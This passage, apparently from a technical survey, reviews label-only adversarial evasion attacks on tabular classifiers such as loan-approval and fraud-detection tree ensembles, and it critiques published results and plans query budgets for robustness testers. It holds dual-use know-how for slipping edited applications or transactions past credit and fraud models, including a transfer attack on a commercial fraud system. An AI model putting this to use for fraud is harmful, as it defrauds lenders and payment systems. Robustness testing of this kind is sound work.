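| Housing, then income | 70, 20, own | 36, 20, own | 1.17 |
| Housing, then debt | 30, 5, own | 30, 8, own | 1.56 |

A single starting row can lead to any of the three local minima, depending only on the order. The last line also reaches 1.20 once the attack restores housing.

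With 20 differing columns, it takes about five queries to find one that flips the label, perhaps fifteen to locate that column's threshold, and up to nineteen to try restoring each of the other columns. One random order therefore takes about 40 queries or fewer, plus any needed to reduce other numeric edits that have to stay, so it is practical for a tester to try several orders.

### Image attacks adapted to loan and fraud data

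Cartella and colleagues used rounding in attacks on a tree ensemble. They modified the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and the score-based ZOO from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library built mostly around image models.

The attacks were tested on the German credit data, which contains 1,000 loan applications with 7 integer and 13 categorical columns. One-hot encoding turned these 20 columns into 61. An XGBoost model was trained to give each application a risk score, and the attacks were run on the 82 risky applications in the test set that it correctly rejected. An attack succeeded if the model accepted the edited application.

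They made four changes:

- **Decision threshold.** The library counts a score below 0.5 as an acceptance. The model rejected applications with scores above 0.192, so the modified attacks use that threshold. ZOO also needed a new loss function based on it.
- **Valid values.** After each modification, the attacks round integers, set negative values to zero where a column must be positive, and choose one category per group.
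- **Custom norm.** The distance gives more weight to columns that a human investigator is likely to check.
- **Fixed columns.** The attacks leave credit history, age, other debtors, and the column for personal status and sex unchanged.

The custom norm multiplies each change by the weight

αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv]

where h is 1 if investigators check the column and 0 if they don't, v is the column's importance to the model, and α and β are settings between 0 and 1. With both set to 0.5, changing a checked column of importance 0.8 has a weight of 0.9, while changing an unchecked one of the same importance has a weight of 0.1. An unchecked column with an importance of 1 costs nothing to change, so this norm can make large edits look small.

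They switched the changes on one after another:

| Result | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, no changes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Success rate, correct threshold | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Invalid values, correct threshold only | 47.6% | 87.0% | 1.6% |
| Checked fields altered, with valid values | 592 | 554 | 159 |
| Checked fields altered, with custom norm added | 214 | 465 | 133 |
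| Checked fields altered, with fixed columns added | 228 | 418 | 153 |

The success rate stayed at 100% in every later configuration, so the jump from 0% came entirely from the threshold and isn't evidence about how to handle categories. The unmodified attacks had stopped at applications with scores between 0.192 and 0.5. The library counted these as successes, but the lender would still reject them. Testers can avoid this mistake by querying the service's final decision, which uses its own threshold, instead of the model's default label.

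Enforcing valid values didn't make any of these attacks fail, unlike the repairs in the intrusion tests. Rounding during the search probably helped, but the attacks could also change an application by any amount. Cartella and colleagues don't report distances or query counts, so we can't tell how close the accepted applications were to the originals.

The experiments assumed that investigators check 10 of the 20 original columns. When the Boundary Attack was restricted to valid values but used the ordinary norm, it changed about seven of those ten per application. The custom norm reduced this to fewer than three. ZOO changed about two even with the ordinary norm. In one application, ZOO changed only the status of the applicant's checking account, from a small positive balance to no account, and the risk score fell from 0.275 to 0.127. An attacker who could see only labels would also have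 found this edit by trying the 41 single swaps.

ZOO succeeded on XGBoost in the credit test but did poorly in the tests by Rajhans and Khawarev. The difference may be because only the latter tests limited how much each column's values could change.

Cartella and colleagues also attacked a fraud detection system in commercial use. They used a substitute model to create 44 edited transactions and submitted them to the real system, which accepted six (13.6%). The system gave 35 of the 44 a lower risk score than the original transaction. This was a transfer attack, so it doesn't show how well a label-only search on the real system would have worked.

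### Discrete searches and the scores they need

Other attacks search the categories directly, without rounding. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) studies tables with too many combinations of categories to try them all. The attack can change at most a fixed number of columns, which is an L0 limit.

The baseline is forward stepwise greedy search, or FSGS. In each round it tries each remaining column with every subset of the columns it has already changed, and keeps the column that most raises the score of a wrong label. The number of subsets doubles each round, so the amount of computation grows quickly.

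Their own method, FEAT, treats the choice of column as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler deciding which slot machine to play next. Each column is a machine, and the reward for changing it is the score of the best wrong label minus the original score of the true one, plus a constant. FEAT next tries the column with the highest value of

mean reward + √(α × variance × log t / n) + log t / n

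where t is the number of rounds so far and n is how often it has tried that column. The last two terms favour columns it has rarely tried. FEAT also ranks the columns by the model's gradient and runs the bandit search only on the top few. A variant called FEAT-B picks those few at random and so needs no gradient.

Bao and colleagues tested the methods on neural networks. The table gives the success rate and the average number of times each attack evaluated the model's scores:

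| Data (maximum changes) | FSGS: scores | FEAT-B: scores | FEAT: scores and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack reports (5) | 80%, 37,000 | 74%, 2,500 | 92%, 111 |
| Malware (14) | 88%, 213,256 | 87%, 9,959 | 91%, 5,923 |
| Health records (6) | 84%, 58,000 | 94%, 7,108 | 94%, 20 |
| Yelp reviews (6) | 97%, 24,000 | 90%, 2,057 | 97%, 887 |

FEAT's small counts don't include the work of computing gradients. The FEAT-B column is the relevant one for an attacker without access to gradients, though even FEAT-B requires scores. Bao and colleagues call FSGS a black-box attack, although it uses scores.

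None of the three methods works unchanged with labels alone. Until the label flips, every change gives the bandit the same reward, so the rewards can't be used to identify useful columns. In the original loan row, changing housing to "own" lowers the income needed for approval from 50 to 36, but the loan is still refused. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that FEAT needs scores and leave hard-label attacks to future work.

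Without the classifier's scores, the greedy search has to try every single swap, then every pair, and so on. In the network data, each report has 20 log entries, each with 1,103 possible replacements. That makes 22,060 single swaps, which a tester might manage, and about 231 million pairs, which is too many. FEAT's theory also doesn't apply to tree ensembles, because it assumes a smooth model.

An attack can get more information from labels by starting at an adversarial row and restoring categories to their original values. Each restoration that keeps the new label reduces the number of changed columns, so the attack can measure its progress without scores. On mixed tables, a bandit search can use the distance to the boundary as its reward. For the loan model, the distance along the income axis is 2.00 for renters and 1.17 for owners, including the swap from "rent" to "own". The search would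 therefore favour "own" even though the swap alone doesn't flip the label. Measuring the distance takes perhaps ten to fifteen queries per combination of categories, while getting a score takes one.

### Boundary on the Table

The attack by Kazoom and colleagues widens its edits to a row until the label flips, uses bisection to reduce them, then moves columns back towards their original values. It uses SHAP values to decide which columns to change and how to measure the changes. A column's SHAP value is the column's share of the difference between the model's output for that row and the model's average output.

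SHAP values enter the attack in three places:

1. **Proposals.** It picks a column with a probability proportional to the size of its SHAP value. For a numeric column it adds a random amount and moves the result into the valid range. For a categorical column it draws a category, favouring those whose SHAP values are similar in size to the current one's.
2. **Bisection.** It measures the gap between the two rows in SHAP values and stops when the gap is below a tolerance.
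3. **Greedy refinement.** It first moves back the column that contributes most to the distance, one step at a time. Categories snap to the nearest valid one.

The distance is

d(x, x′)² = Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²

where wⱼ is the size of column j's SHAP value. Changes to influential columns therefore cost more, although the proposals choose those same columns more often. The weights also depend on the model, so distances for two models aren't on the same scale.

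Kazoom and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets and eight models. Five of the models were logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and CatBoost. The others were TabPFN, a transformer pretrained for small tables, and the language model RoBERTa with and without fine-tuning. The attack used a step size of 0.1 and at most 10 iterations:

| Dataset | Success rate | Average iterations |
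|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 95.4–97.6%; untuned RoBERTa 100% | 10; untuned RoBERTa 6.1 |
| Credit card approval | 95.7–97.6%; untuned RoBERTa 100% | 10; untuned RoBERTa 5.4 |
| Titanic survival | 100% | 4.3–7.4 |
| Balance scale | 100% | 3.3–7.6 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 3.6–7.5 |

These high success rates are hard to interpret because the paper sets no numerical limit on perturbation size and doesn't report the sizes reached. Without a limit, an attacker can succeed on any row by replacing it with another row that already has the desired label, so the success rate would be 100% for any model that ever predicts that label. The reported rates therefore measure how often this search finished within ten iterations, and are weak evidence of how easily a small edit changes the label.

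The success figures may also include rows that the model had already misclassified, because the attack needs only a label other than the true one. Kazoom and colleagues don't say whether they excluded these rows. Untuned RoBERTa classified only 22.5% of the tic-tac-toe rows correctly, so up to 77.5% may have counted as successes before any edit.

The paper claims "a small number of queries" but reports no query counts. One iteration may use several queries, and the paper doesn't define which parts of the attack an iteration covers. With K set to 10 and the 54 columns of the forest cover data, the paper's K × d bound would allow 540 queries for refinement alone. The paper gives 3 to 8 as the typical number of iterations, but 14 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset average exactly 10, the maximum, so every run in those combinations used all ten iterations, including the successful ones.

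### SHAP values from labels alone

Kazoom and colleagues say that the attack needs no scores or gradients, but they don't explain how it gets the SHAP values. If the attack calculates them from the model's scores or tree structure, it isn't decision-based. A substitute model could supply them, but the attacker would then need data to train it.

Labels alone can also supply SHAP values, but this requires labelling extra rows. To compare the original loan row with (70, 5, own), we count a refusal as 0 and an approval as 1. Each of the three columns can take its value from either row, which gives eight rows to label. Changing either income or debt alone gets an approval. Changing housing alone does not, and adding it to another change makes no difference. Income and debt therefore each get a SHAP value of 0.5, and housing gets 0.

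In this example, the attack would never propose a change of housing, so it could not reach the owner row. But because housing has a weight of zero, the owner row is the nearest by the attack's own distance, at 0.42 compared with 0.85 for the debt row and 1.41 for the income row. A larger set of comparison rows would probably give housing some weight, but it would also take more queries. Nine tic-tac-toe squares already give 512 combinations for each comparison row, far more than the handful of iterations in the results.

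### Categories in the published procedure

The attack's rules for categories also need work before anyone can use them. The proposal formula gives category v′ a probability proportional to

exp(−(|SHAP(v)| − |SHAP(v′)|)² / 2σ²)

where v is the current category and σ controls the size of the jumps. The current category always has the highest value, because its difference from itself is zero. If "rent" has a SHAP value of 0.4, "own" has 0.1 and σ is 0.1, the attack chooses "own" only about 1% of the time. An implementation should at least exclude the current category.

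Using absolute values also means that a loan purpose that pushes strongly towards refusal and one that pushes equally strongly towards approval have a distance of zero between them.

Bisection may never finish if changing a category flips the label. Suppose the model labels (40, 20, rent) as refused and (40, 20, own) as approved. No valid row lies between them, so the gap can't shrink below the difference between the two categories. If the tolerance is smaller than that difference, the search never reaches it. The search should stop when no valid row remains between its two ends.

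A step size of 0.1 causes a related problem during refinement. A tenth of the way from "own" to "rent" snaps back to "own", so a column with two categories never returns to its original value. On (30, 8, own), the attack would keep the unnecessary housing change and stop at 1.56 instead of 1.20. For categories, the attack should try the original value directly.

The pseudocode doesn't match this description of refinement either. It moves the original row towards the adversarial one, then checks the adversarial row, whose label has already changed. As written, it returns that row without refining it. Anyone reproducing the results would have to guess which procedure produced them.

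In the tic-tac-toe data, changing a single feature can produce an impossible board. All nine columns are categories (cross, nought or blank), and each row is a final board from a game in which crosses moved first. Changing a cross to a nought on a full board leaves four crosses and five noughts, which can't happen in such a game. The attack is supposed to respect each dataset's rules, but the paper doesn't list the rules it applied or explain what a step of 0.1 means when every column is a category.

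The experiments do not compare the attack with the Boundary Attack or HopSkipJump. For the credit card data, the paper compares its rates with those from two earlier studies. On a decision tree, another black-box attack reached 32.4%, while the paper's own reached 95.7%. However, the trees differ, with accuracies of 85.0% and 76.9%, and the comparison does not match the attacks by perturbation size or query count.

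These questions concern the version of 5 October 2025, the latest with full text. Kazoom and colleagues withdrew the paper on 23 November 2025 with the comment "Paper revision", leaving only the abstract. The basic sequence of expansion, bisection and restoring columns doesn't depend on SHAP, so a tester can run it with randomly chosen columns and an ordinary distance, and record the sizes and queries that the paper leaves out.

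## Choosing the first adversarial row

A local search stays near the part of the decision boundary it reaches first, so the starting row often determines the result. Suppose a search on the loan model keeps the starting row's housing status, moves along the boundary to make the change smaller, and undoes unneeded edits at the end. Three starting rows then give three different results. The size of a change is again its Euclidean length, with money divided by 10 and a change of housing counted as 1.

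| Starting row | Size at the start | Final row | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 20, rent | 4.00 | 50, 20, rent | 2.00 |
| 60, 20, own | 3.16 | 36, 20, own | 1.17 |
| 30, 5, rent | 1.50 | 30, 8, rent | 1.20 |

The search from (70, 20, rent) ends at the local minimum on the renters' income threshold, and more queries won't move it.

The search from (60, 20, own) has a different limit, because holding the category at "own" keeps the size of the change at 1.00 or more.

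The intrusion tests by Silva and colleagues probably show this floor. Their detector used two categorical columns, and their distance adds 2 for each category swap. With the results forced into valid form, the median distance was 2.0 for the Boundary Attack and 4.0 for HopSkipJump. The median of 4.0 suggests that HopSkipJump typically swapped both categories and barely changed the numbers, so a longer numeric search would have reduced the distance very little. A2PM changed the label of about twice as many records at a median distance of 2.05, or roughly one swap.

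### Random noise and library defaults

Attacks that start from random noise need no data beyond the range of each column. In *Improving Adversarial Attacks on Decision Tree Ensembles*, Pigmans (2024) describes how the standard implementations draw the starting row. The Boundary Attack draws uniformly from the whole search space, HopSkipJump draws uniformly around the original row, and Sign-OPT draws from a normal distribution centred on that row.

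An attack that starts from random noise is more likely to reach the parts of the boundary that take up the most room. Suppose the attack draws incomes uniformly from 0 to 200 and debts uniformly from 0 to 100, and picks each housing value with equal probability. The loan model approves about 80% of these rows, so finding a start is easy. But when the attack bisects from the approved renters towards the original row, only about 3% of them lead to the debt threshold. The other 97% lead to the income threshold and a final size of 2.00, because debts below 8 cover only a small part of the range.

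Ready-made software can make the draws much worse than this. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.hop_skip_jump* contains a version of HopSkipJump that accepts tables. By default it draws up to 100 random rows, takes the first one with a different label, and bisects from there. It draws every column from the same range, from the lowest value anywhere in the submitted table to the highest.

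In a loan table with incomes up to 200, a housing column coded 0 or 1 could therefore start at 140. Submitting only the original row makes the range too narrow: with "rent" coded as 0, it is 0 to 30, and the attack also clips every later row to it. Income can never reach 50, or even 36, so the attack can reach only the debt threshold. Scaling every column to between 0 and 1, and submitting enough rows to cover that range, avoids both problems, though the housing value will still usually be a fraction.

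A shared range might also explain the value of 247,739 that Silva and colleagues found in a 0/1 column, since one of their numeric columns counts bytes. They ran the attacks with default settings but don't describe how their tool draws starting rows. Without validity rules, both untargeted attacks had the same median distance, 147.22. Silva and colleagues think the medians matched because so many attacks succeeded. Or both attacks may have started from the same kind of distant row and got stuck early.

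If all 100 draws fail, the Holistic AI code returns the original row unchanged. The distance for that row is then zero, which looks like extreme fragility even though the search never began. A tester who averages the distances should therefore count failed starts separately.

The code also accepts a starting row from the user, which is usually the better option. Its mask keeps fixed columns at the original row's values, not the starting row's. To keep the starting row's categories instead, the tester can attack a copy of the original row that already has those categories, then add the distance between the original row and the copy to the distance the attack finds. The classifier must still give the copy the original label.

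### When the wanted label is rare

If a share q of random rows gets the wanted label, the chance that 100 draws all miss it is

(1 − q)^100

If a fraction q of the space the attack draws from has the label it needs, the chance that 100 independent draws all miss is (1 − q)^100. This is 37% when q is 1%, and 90% when q is 0.1%. The label's share of that space can differ from its share of the data. A tree ensemble may give the label only when several columns fall in narrow ranges together. If five columns must each lie in a particular fifth of their range, one uniform draw in 3,125 gets the label, and 100 draws succeed only about 3% of the time.

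Starting from a real row with the wanted label avoids the problem, provided the tester has one. In the sample used by Silva and colleagues, the detector assigned label 0, harmless traffic, to 263 of the 1,000 records and label 3 to only 49. At those rates, a tester would need to label about 190 records to collect 50 starting rows for label 0, and about 1,020 to collect 50 for label 3. The tester can reuse the labelled records for every original row in the test, so the labelling adds little work per row.

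The starting row's label must come from the current model, using the lender's own decision threshold. A loan that a bank once approved can't serve as a starting row if the current model would refuse it. Using the library's default threshold spoiled the first experiment by Cartella and colleagues.

Fraudsters can usually find a starting row more easily than testers can, because they want their payment to be classified as legitimate and most payments already are. Starting rows are scarce when the wanted label is rare, for example when a strict lender approves few applicants.

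### Choosing among real rows

The simplest method is to pick a random row of the wanted class. The tabular Boundary Attack in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* does this, regardless of how close the row is to the original. The method needs only one row of that class, but a distant row may differ from the original in many categorical features. Each of these differences raises the minimum distance the attack can reach until it restores the original category.

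Choosing the nearest row of the target class requires more labelled data and a distance metric, but no extra queries once the labels are known. That row is already adversarial, so even before the search begins, its distance from the original row is an upper bound on the minimal perturbation.

Starting from the nearest adversarial row doesn't always produce the smallest change. Suppose the bank has approved applicants at (51, 20, rent) and (55, 12, own), which are 2.10 and 2.81 from the original row. Bisection from the renter ends at a distance of 2.00, but bisection from the owner, with housing held fixed, ends at income 36 and debt 18.1, a distance of 1.18.

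A better rule is to bisect from several rows before choosing one. Reza, Rahmati and colleagues tested this in *CGBA* (2023) for targeted attacks on ImageNet photographs. Starting from one random image of the target class, bisection reached a distance of about 85 in about 20 queries. Using the best of 50 such images lowered the distance by more than 30 and took only about 110 more queries.

That is about two queries per extra image, far too few to bisect from each. It takes fewer queries to test each new direction once at the best distance so far, as Sign-OPT does, and bisect only if that row has the wanted label. If the directions are in random order, the kth is the best so far with probability 1/k, so on average about 3.5 of the 49 directions after the first need bisection. With 20 queries per bisection, the expected total is 49 + 3.5 × 20, or about 119 queries, close to the number reported.

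The gain from choosing among several starting images is large compared with that from early refinement. In the main ImageNet experiments by Reza and colleagues, HopSkipJump's targeted attack on one network started from a single random image and had a median distance of 64 after 1,000 queries. Choosing from 50 images brought the distance below about 55 in roughly 130 queries. The two figures may come from different sets of images, so the comparison is rough. CGBA also converged faster from the better start.

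The search could also start from a prototype, such as the average of the rows in a class. In the targeted version of their tabular attack, Kazoom and colleagues favour edits that bring the row closer to such an average, measured in SHAP values. They compute the average from a set of rows of the target class, such as training rows, but don't test whether this works better than starting from a real row.

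The average of several rows can have the wrong label even when every row has the right one. The loan model approves renters at (60, 30) and (20, 4) but refuses their average, (40, 17). Averaging also produces fractional values for categorical features. The real row closest to the average is valid, so it makes a safer prototype, but it represents only the middle of the class, so the tester should treat it as one candidate among several.

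| Source | What the tester needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Range and type of each column | Misses rare labels and small regions |
| Random row of the wanted class | One suitable row | May be distant and differ in many categories |
| Nearest row of the wanted class | Many labelled rows | May end farther away than another row |
| Best of K rows after bisection | K suitable rows and some queries | May discard a row that would improve later |
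| Prototype | Many rows of the wanted class | May be invalid or have the wrong label |

### Building a start from pieces of another row

A starting row can take only some of its values from a row of the target class. In *Copy and Paste*, Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (2019) made starting images by pasting small patches from the target class into the original photograph. They wanted each starting image to be close to the original and to differ from it in few places, so that the search could ignore the rest.

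One attack on image classifiers used a second model to find the parts of each target-class image that mattered most for its label. It then made 50 candidates with patches of random size and position, ranked them by distance from the original, and queried the classifier with them in that order until one had the target label. This usually took no more than ten queries.

They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images with an improved Boundary Attack. An attack succeeded when the Euclidean distance fell below 25.89:

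| Start | Success by 500 queries | By 5,000 | By 15,000 | Median queries to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest image of the target class | 4% | 46% | 80% | 5,485 |
| Pasted patches | 29% | 75% | 90% | 1,541 |
| Pasted patches, attack settings tuned | 32% | 86% | 96% | 1,028 |

Changing the start cut the median by 72%, and tuning the attack to suit the new starts brought the total reduction to 81%. The baseline already started from the closest image of the target class, so even the nearest complete example could be improved on substantially. However, Diehl and colleagues question whether a photograph with a dog pasted into it should count as adversarial, since it may now actually contain a dog.

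On a table, the equivalent is to copy a few columns from an approved row into the original row. The previous section did this one column after another. Following the ranking in *Copy and Paste*, the attack would list several combinations of columns and query the closest first. If the approved row is (70, 5, own), copying only housing gives a row at distance 1.00, which the model refuses. Copying only debt gives (30, 5, rent) at distance 1.50, which the model approves, and bisection then reduces the distance to 1.20.

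Stopping there would miss (70, 20, own), which leads to the owner row at 1.17. This combination ranks far down the list because its income is still 70, which puts it at a distance of 4.12. A tester should therefore also test some combinations with large numeric changes, especially ones with different categories.

### How much starts matter on tree ensembles

Published tests on mixed tables don't appear to compare these sources of starting rows for a label-only attack. Neither Kazoom and colleagues nor Silva and colleagues varied the starting rows separately. The most detailed evidence on trees comes from Pigmans's master's thesis, which used the Leaf Tuple Attack, a white-box search that reads the tree structure.

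He tested boosted trees on nine datasets, three of which contain images. All columns were scaled to between 0 and 1. For the first 100 test rows of each dataset, he increased the number of random starts per row from 2 to 100, or to 50 on the image datasets, and repeated each attack 50 times. The average distance fell on every dataset as the number of starts grew. It fell more slowly at higher numbers of starts but generally kept falling up to the largest number tested. On breast cancer, the smallest model, it stopped falling because the attack had reached the exact minimum for every row.

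He then attacked each row from 1,000 random starts and compared the resulting L∞ distances with exact minima from a solver. Rows in the same dataset differed greatly:

- On the breast cancer model, which has four trees, most rows reached the minimum from almost any start. About 16 of the 100 rows took more than a few attempts on average, and none took more than 50.
- On ijcnn, which has 22 numeric columns and a model of 60 trees, some rows were easy, while others never reached the minimum in 1,000 attempts. For a single row, the best and worst results could differ by about 0.4.
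- On handwritten digits, with 400 trees, most rows never reached the minimum, and the results for one row differed by as much as 0.8.

Every dataset also had rows for which the search reached the minimum from every start. Using the same number of starts for every row therefore means running too many searches on easy rows and too few on hard ones.

These counts won't apply directly to a labels-only attack. The Leaf Tuple Attack uses the leaves' locations, so it can change several columns at once to reach another leaf. A search that uses only labels probably gets stuck more often and needs more starts. The tests also had no rules about valid categories.

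### Alternatives that mostly failed to beat random starts

Pigmans tried several ways of choosing better starts for the same attack. The usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every column, then bisects towards the original row. He first tried narrower noise. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the average distance on the breast cancer dataset fell by about 15%, but only because the attack found no start for about 10% of the rows. Those rows had large minimal perturbations, so leaving them out lowered the average. On the rows that every setting could attack, the narrowest noise was slightly worse, and the others performed about the same.

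This mistake is easy to repeat with label-only attacks. Two methods can be compared only on rows where both found a starting point, and the number of failures should be reported with the average.

He then moved the noise away from the original row, so that each column shifted up or down by a typical amount of 0.1 to 0.9. Shifts of 0.5 to 0.7 beat the usual noise on the first 100 rows of ijcnn but did worse than it on the next 100. An improvement from tuning the noise on a few rows may therefore not hold for the whole table.

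A pair of fixed starting directions, one moving every column up and the other moving every column down, did worse than two random starts on digits and ijcnn. The fixed pair did much better on breast cancer, but flipping the direction of three columns removed the advantage, so the good result was probably luck.

Trying every combination of moving each column up or down didn't solve this. On breast cancer, which has 10 columns, trying all 1,024 combinations gave a worse average than 50 random starts. On diabetes, which has 8 columns, trying all 256 did about as well as 50 random starts. A likely reason is that these directions change every column by a large amount, while random noise leaves some columns almost untouched. Methods such as ADBA, which consider only directions of this kind, may have the same problem.

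Reusing earlier results was the most promising alternative. For each new row, the attack took the best adversarial rows it had found for earlier rows of the same class and started from the five closest to the new row. At first this did much worse than five random starts on breast cancer and about as well on digits and ijcnn. After the attack had collected results from another 100 rows, this method did about as well as 50 random starts on breast cancer, slightly better than five random starts on ijcnn, and still about the same as five on digits.

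In a label-only test, old adversarial rows are a useful addition to random starts because keeping them takes no queries and checking each one takes only one. Using them alone would concentrate every search on the parts of the boundary that earlier searches happened to find.

### The chance of reaching the best region

Suppose a random start leads to the best region with probability p. It misses with probability 1 − p. If the starts are independent, all k miss with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

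1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent start succeeds with probability p = 0.05, 30 starts have a 79% chance of at least one success, and 50 have a 92% chance. Reaching 95% takes 59 starts, or 299 if p is 0.01.

The starts are often less independent than the formula assumes. For example, the 50 nearest approved applicants may all be renters with high incomes. They would then behave like one start, and perhaps none would lead to the owner row. Choosing starts that differ in their categories is more useful than adding near-copies.

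The formula also applies to one original row at a time. Suppose p is 0.5 for half the rows in a test and 0.001 for the rest, similar to the mix of easy and hard rows that Pigmans found. With 30 starts, the search succeeds on nearly all the easy rows but only 3% of the hard ones, or about 51% overall. Putting the average p of 0.25 into the formula would give almost 100%.

The tester doesn't know p, because it depends on a region the search may never have found. Thirty starts can agree on one distance and still miss a closer region. If that region attracts 1% of starts, all 30 will miss it with a probability of 74%. Agreement is therefore much stronger evidence against a large missed region than against a small one.

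### BOSH: sharing queries among many starts

Running a full attack from every start wastes queries on searches that are clearly going badly, so Xiao and colleagues designed BOSH to stop these early. They had seen Sign-OPT's results vary threefold on boosted trees, and less widely on a neural network, where they used about 400 random starts. A white-box gradient attack on that network varied even less, from 1.41 to 1.47. Their explanation for the difference is that label-only attacks move along the boundary, while gradient attacks can also move through the regions on either side.

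BOSH runs on top of an existing attack and keeps a pool of directions from the original row:

1. Draw a number of random directions, such as 30, and run the base attack on each for a limited time.
2. Measure the distance to the boundary along each direction and discard the worst part of the pool, typically half.
3. Use all the directions recorded so far to choose new ones, and add these to the pool.
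4. Repeat, with a longer run before each cut.

To choose new directions, BOSH divides the recorded ones into the best 20% and the other 80%, then estimates the density of each group. It draws candidates from the density of the best 20% and computes the ratio of that density to the density of the other 80% at each candidate. According to the mathematical argument, BOSH should prefer candidates with a high ratio. The published pseudocode instead keeps the candidate with the lowest ratio, so anyone implementing BOSH should check this step.

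The query costs come from 100 handwritten digits and a neural network, with Sign-OPT as the base attack:

| Method | Initial directions | Mean L2 distance | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 1 | 1.07 | 25,456 |
| Sign-OPT, full run from each start | 30 | 0.98 | 771,283 |
| Sign-OPT, full run from each start | 100 | 0.91 | 2,567,382 |
| Halving without new directions | 30 | 0.99 | 161,183 |
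| BOSH | 30 | 0.91 | 252,014 |
| BOSH | 100 | 0.87 | 829,865 |

Halving alone nearly matched 30 full runs with about a fifth of the queries. Adding new directions took more queries but reduced the distance to 0.91. Reaching that distance otherwise took 100 full runs and ten times as many queries. The best final direction was usually one of the new ones. Starting with more than about 30 directions brought only small further gains.

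BOSH helped more on trees. On the HIGGS table, it reduced OPT's mean L2 distance on a boosted-tree model by 39%, from 0.169 to 0.103, and raised the share of rows with a distance below 0.15 from 52% to 81%. On boosted trees for handwritten digits, the mean fell by 24%, from 0.952 to 0.722. Xiao and colleagues attribute the larger gains to the many local minima in tree models.

The HIGGS result shows that one run of OPT badly overstated the minimal perturbation on many rows. It is weaker evidence for BOSH's particular method, because BOSH was compared with a single run, not with several ordinary runs using the same total number of queries. The paper gives no query counts for HIGGS. On the digits network, BOSH used about 11 times as many queries as OPT (983,283 versus 91,834). OPT used roughly 30,000 queries on HIGGS in its original test, so a similar increase would mean more than 300,000 queries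 per row.

Few testers have the resources to do that for every row of a table. Estimating densities over directions is also awkward when the starting rows have different categorical values. Stopping weak searches early is easier to adapt to tables, because it requires only each search's current distance from the original row.

### Spending a fixed query budget

Suppose a tester has 5,000 queries for each original row, a table with 20 columns, and a stock of rows that the model has already labelled. A single long search would have a 5% chance of reaching a region with p = 0.05. Ten searches of 500 queries would have a 40% chance. Screening 50 starts raises the chance that at least one leads there to 92%, although later cuts may discard it. One possible split is:

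| Stage | Starts | Queries for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check categories and bisect roughly | 50 | 7 | 350 |
| Try original values column by column | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Run a short boundary search | 8 | 200 | 1,600 |
| Continue the best searches | 2 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Test swaps and other directions from the best row | 1 | 1,050 | 1,050 |

The split is a starting point for a trial on a few rows, not a tested optimum. It works as follows:

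1. **Collect varied starts.** Take some of the nearest rows with the wanted label, some random ones, and some old adversarial rows. Include as many combinations of categories as possible. If there are too few real rows, add noise, but draw each column from its own valid values.
2. **Screen them.** Put each start's categories into the original row and query the result. If the label changes, no numeric edit is needed. Otherwise, hold those categories and bisect six times, which narrows the gap to 1/64 of its initial length.
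3. **Restore columns before ranking.** Keep 20 starts, with different categories among them, and try each changed column at its original value. A start at (54, 5, rent) shows why the order matters. Bisection takes it to income 49.2 and debt 8, at a distance of 2.26, which looks worse than the income row at 2.00. Restoring income then brings it down to 1.20.
4. **Drop duplicates.** Searches that hold the same categories and have stopped at the same thresholds will probably end together. Keep one of them and give the free places to different starts.
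5. **Refine in rounds.** Run HopSkipJump or a similar search briefly on the best eight, then continue with the best two. On a table with 20 columns, starting with 30 probes instead of 100 leaves room for more iterations in the short runs.
6. **Use the reserve on the best row.** Test category swaps with the numeric edits shortened to fit, as described in the previous section. Query random directions at the current best distance, and bisect along any that change the label. Finish by trying the original value of each edited column again.

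With only 500 queries, the tester could use 140 to screen 20 starts, 100 to restore columns on the best five, and the remaining 260 to refine one. If each start has probability p = 0.05 of leading to the best region, there is still a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 does.

When the budget covers a whole table, the rows don't all need the same number of starts. After the first round, the tester can move queries from rows where many varied starts reached the same best distance to rows where only one did. The tester should store each result with the number of starts, the number that failed, and the number that reached the best distance, so that a later test can add new starts without repeating the old ones.

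## Testing how close the result is to the true minimum

A tester who owns a tree ensemble can calculate the minimal perturbation from the trees and use it to grade a labels-only attack. The loan model approves rows in only three regions, so this calculation can be done by hand. The nearest row in a region keeps each column's original value where the region allows it and otherwise takes the closest permitted value. Under the same Euclidean distance as before, the nearest rows are the income row (50, 20, rent) at 2.00, the owner row (36, 20, own) at 1.17 and the debt row (30, 8, rent) at 1.20.

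The minimal perturbation is therefore 1.17. An attack that returned 2.00 overstated it by a factor of 1.7, while one that returned 1.20 came within 3% of it.

Listing every region is infeasible for a large ensemble, because each choice of one leaf per tree can define a separate region. The HIGGS model that Zhang and colleagues attacked has 300 trees, each up to eight splits deep. If every tree had 256 leaves, there would be 256^300 combinations, a number with more than 700 digits. Many combinations are impossible, such as those that require an income both above 50 and below 36, but far too many remain to list.

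### The exact programme for tree ensembles

In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) expressed the problem as a mixed-integer linear programme, which minimises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints, with some variables limited to 0 or 1. General-purpose solvers can find the best solution and prove that no better one exists.

The loan model, drawn as one tree, has four split tests. Each gets a variable that is 1 if the candidate row passes the test and 0 if it fails: D for debt of at most 8, H for owning a home, I36 for income of at least 36, and I50 for income of at least 50. Five more variables, a to e, mark the leaf that the row reaches:

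| Leaf | Conditions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| a | debt at most 8 | approve |
| b | debt above 8, own, income at least 36 | approve |
| c | debt above 8, own, income below 36 | refuse |
| d | debt above 8, rent, income at least 50 | approve |
| e | debt above 8, rent, income below 50 | refuse |

The constraints make these variables describe a possible row:

- I50 ≤ I36, because an income of at least 50 is also at least 36.
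- a + b + c + d + e = 1, because a row reaches exactly one leaf.
- D = a, because only rows with low debt reach leaf a.
- b + c ≤ H ≤ 1 − (d + e), which ties the housing test to the leaves below it.
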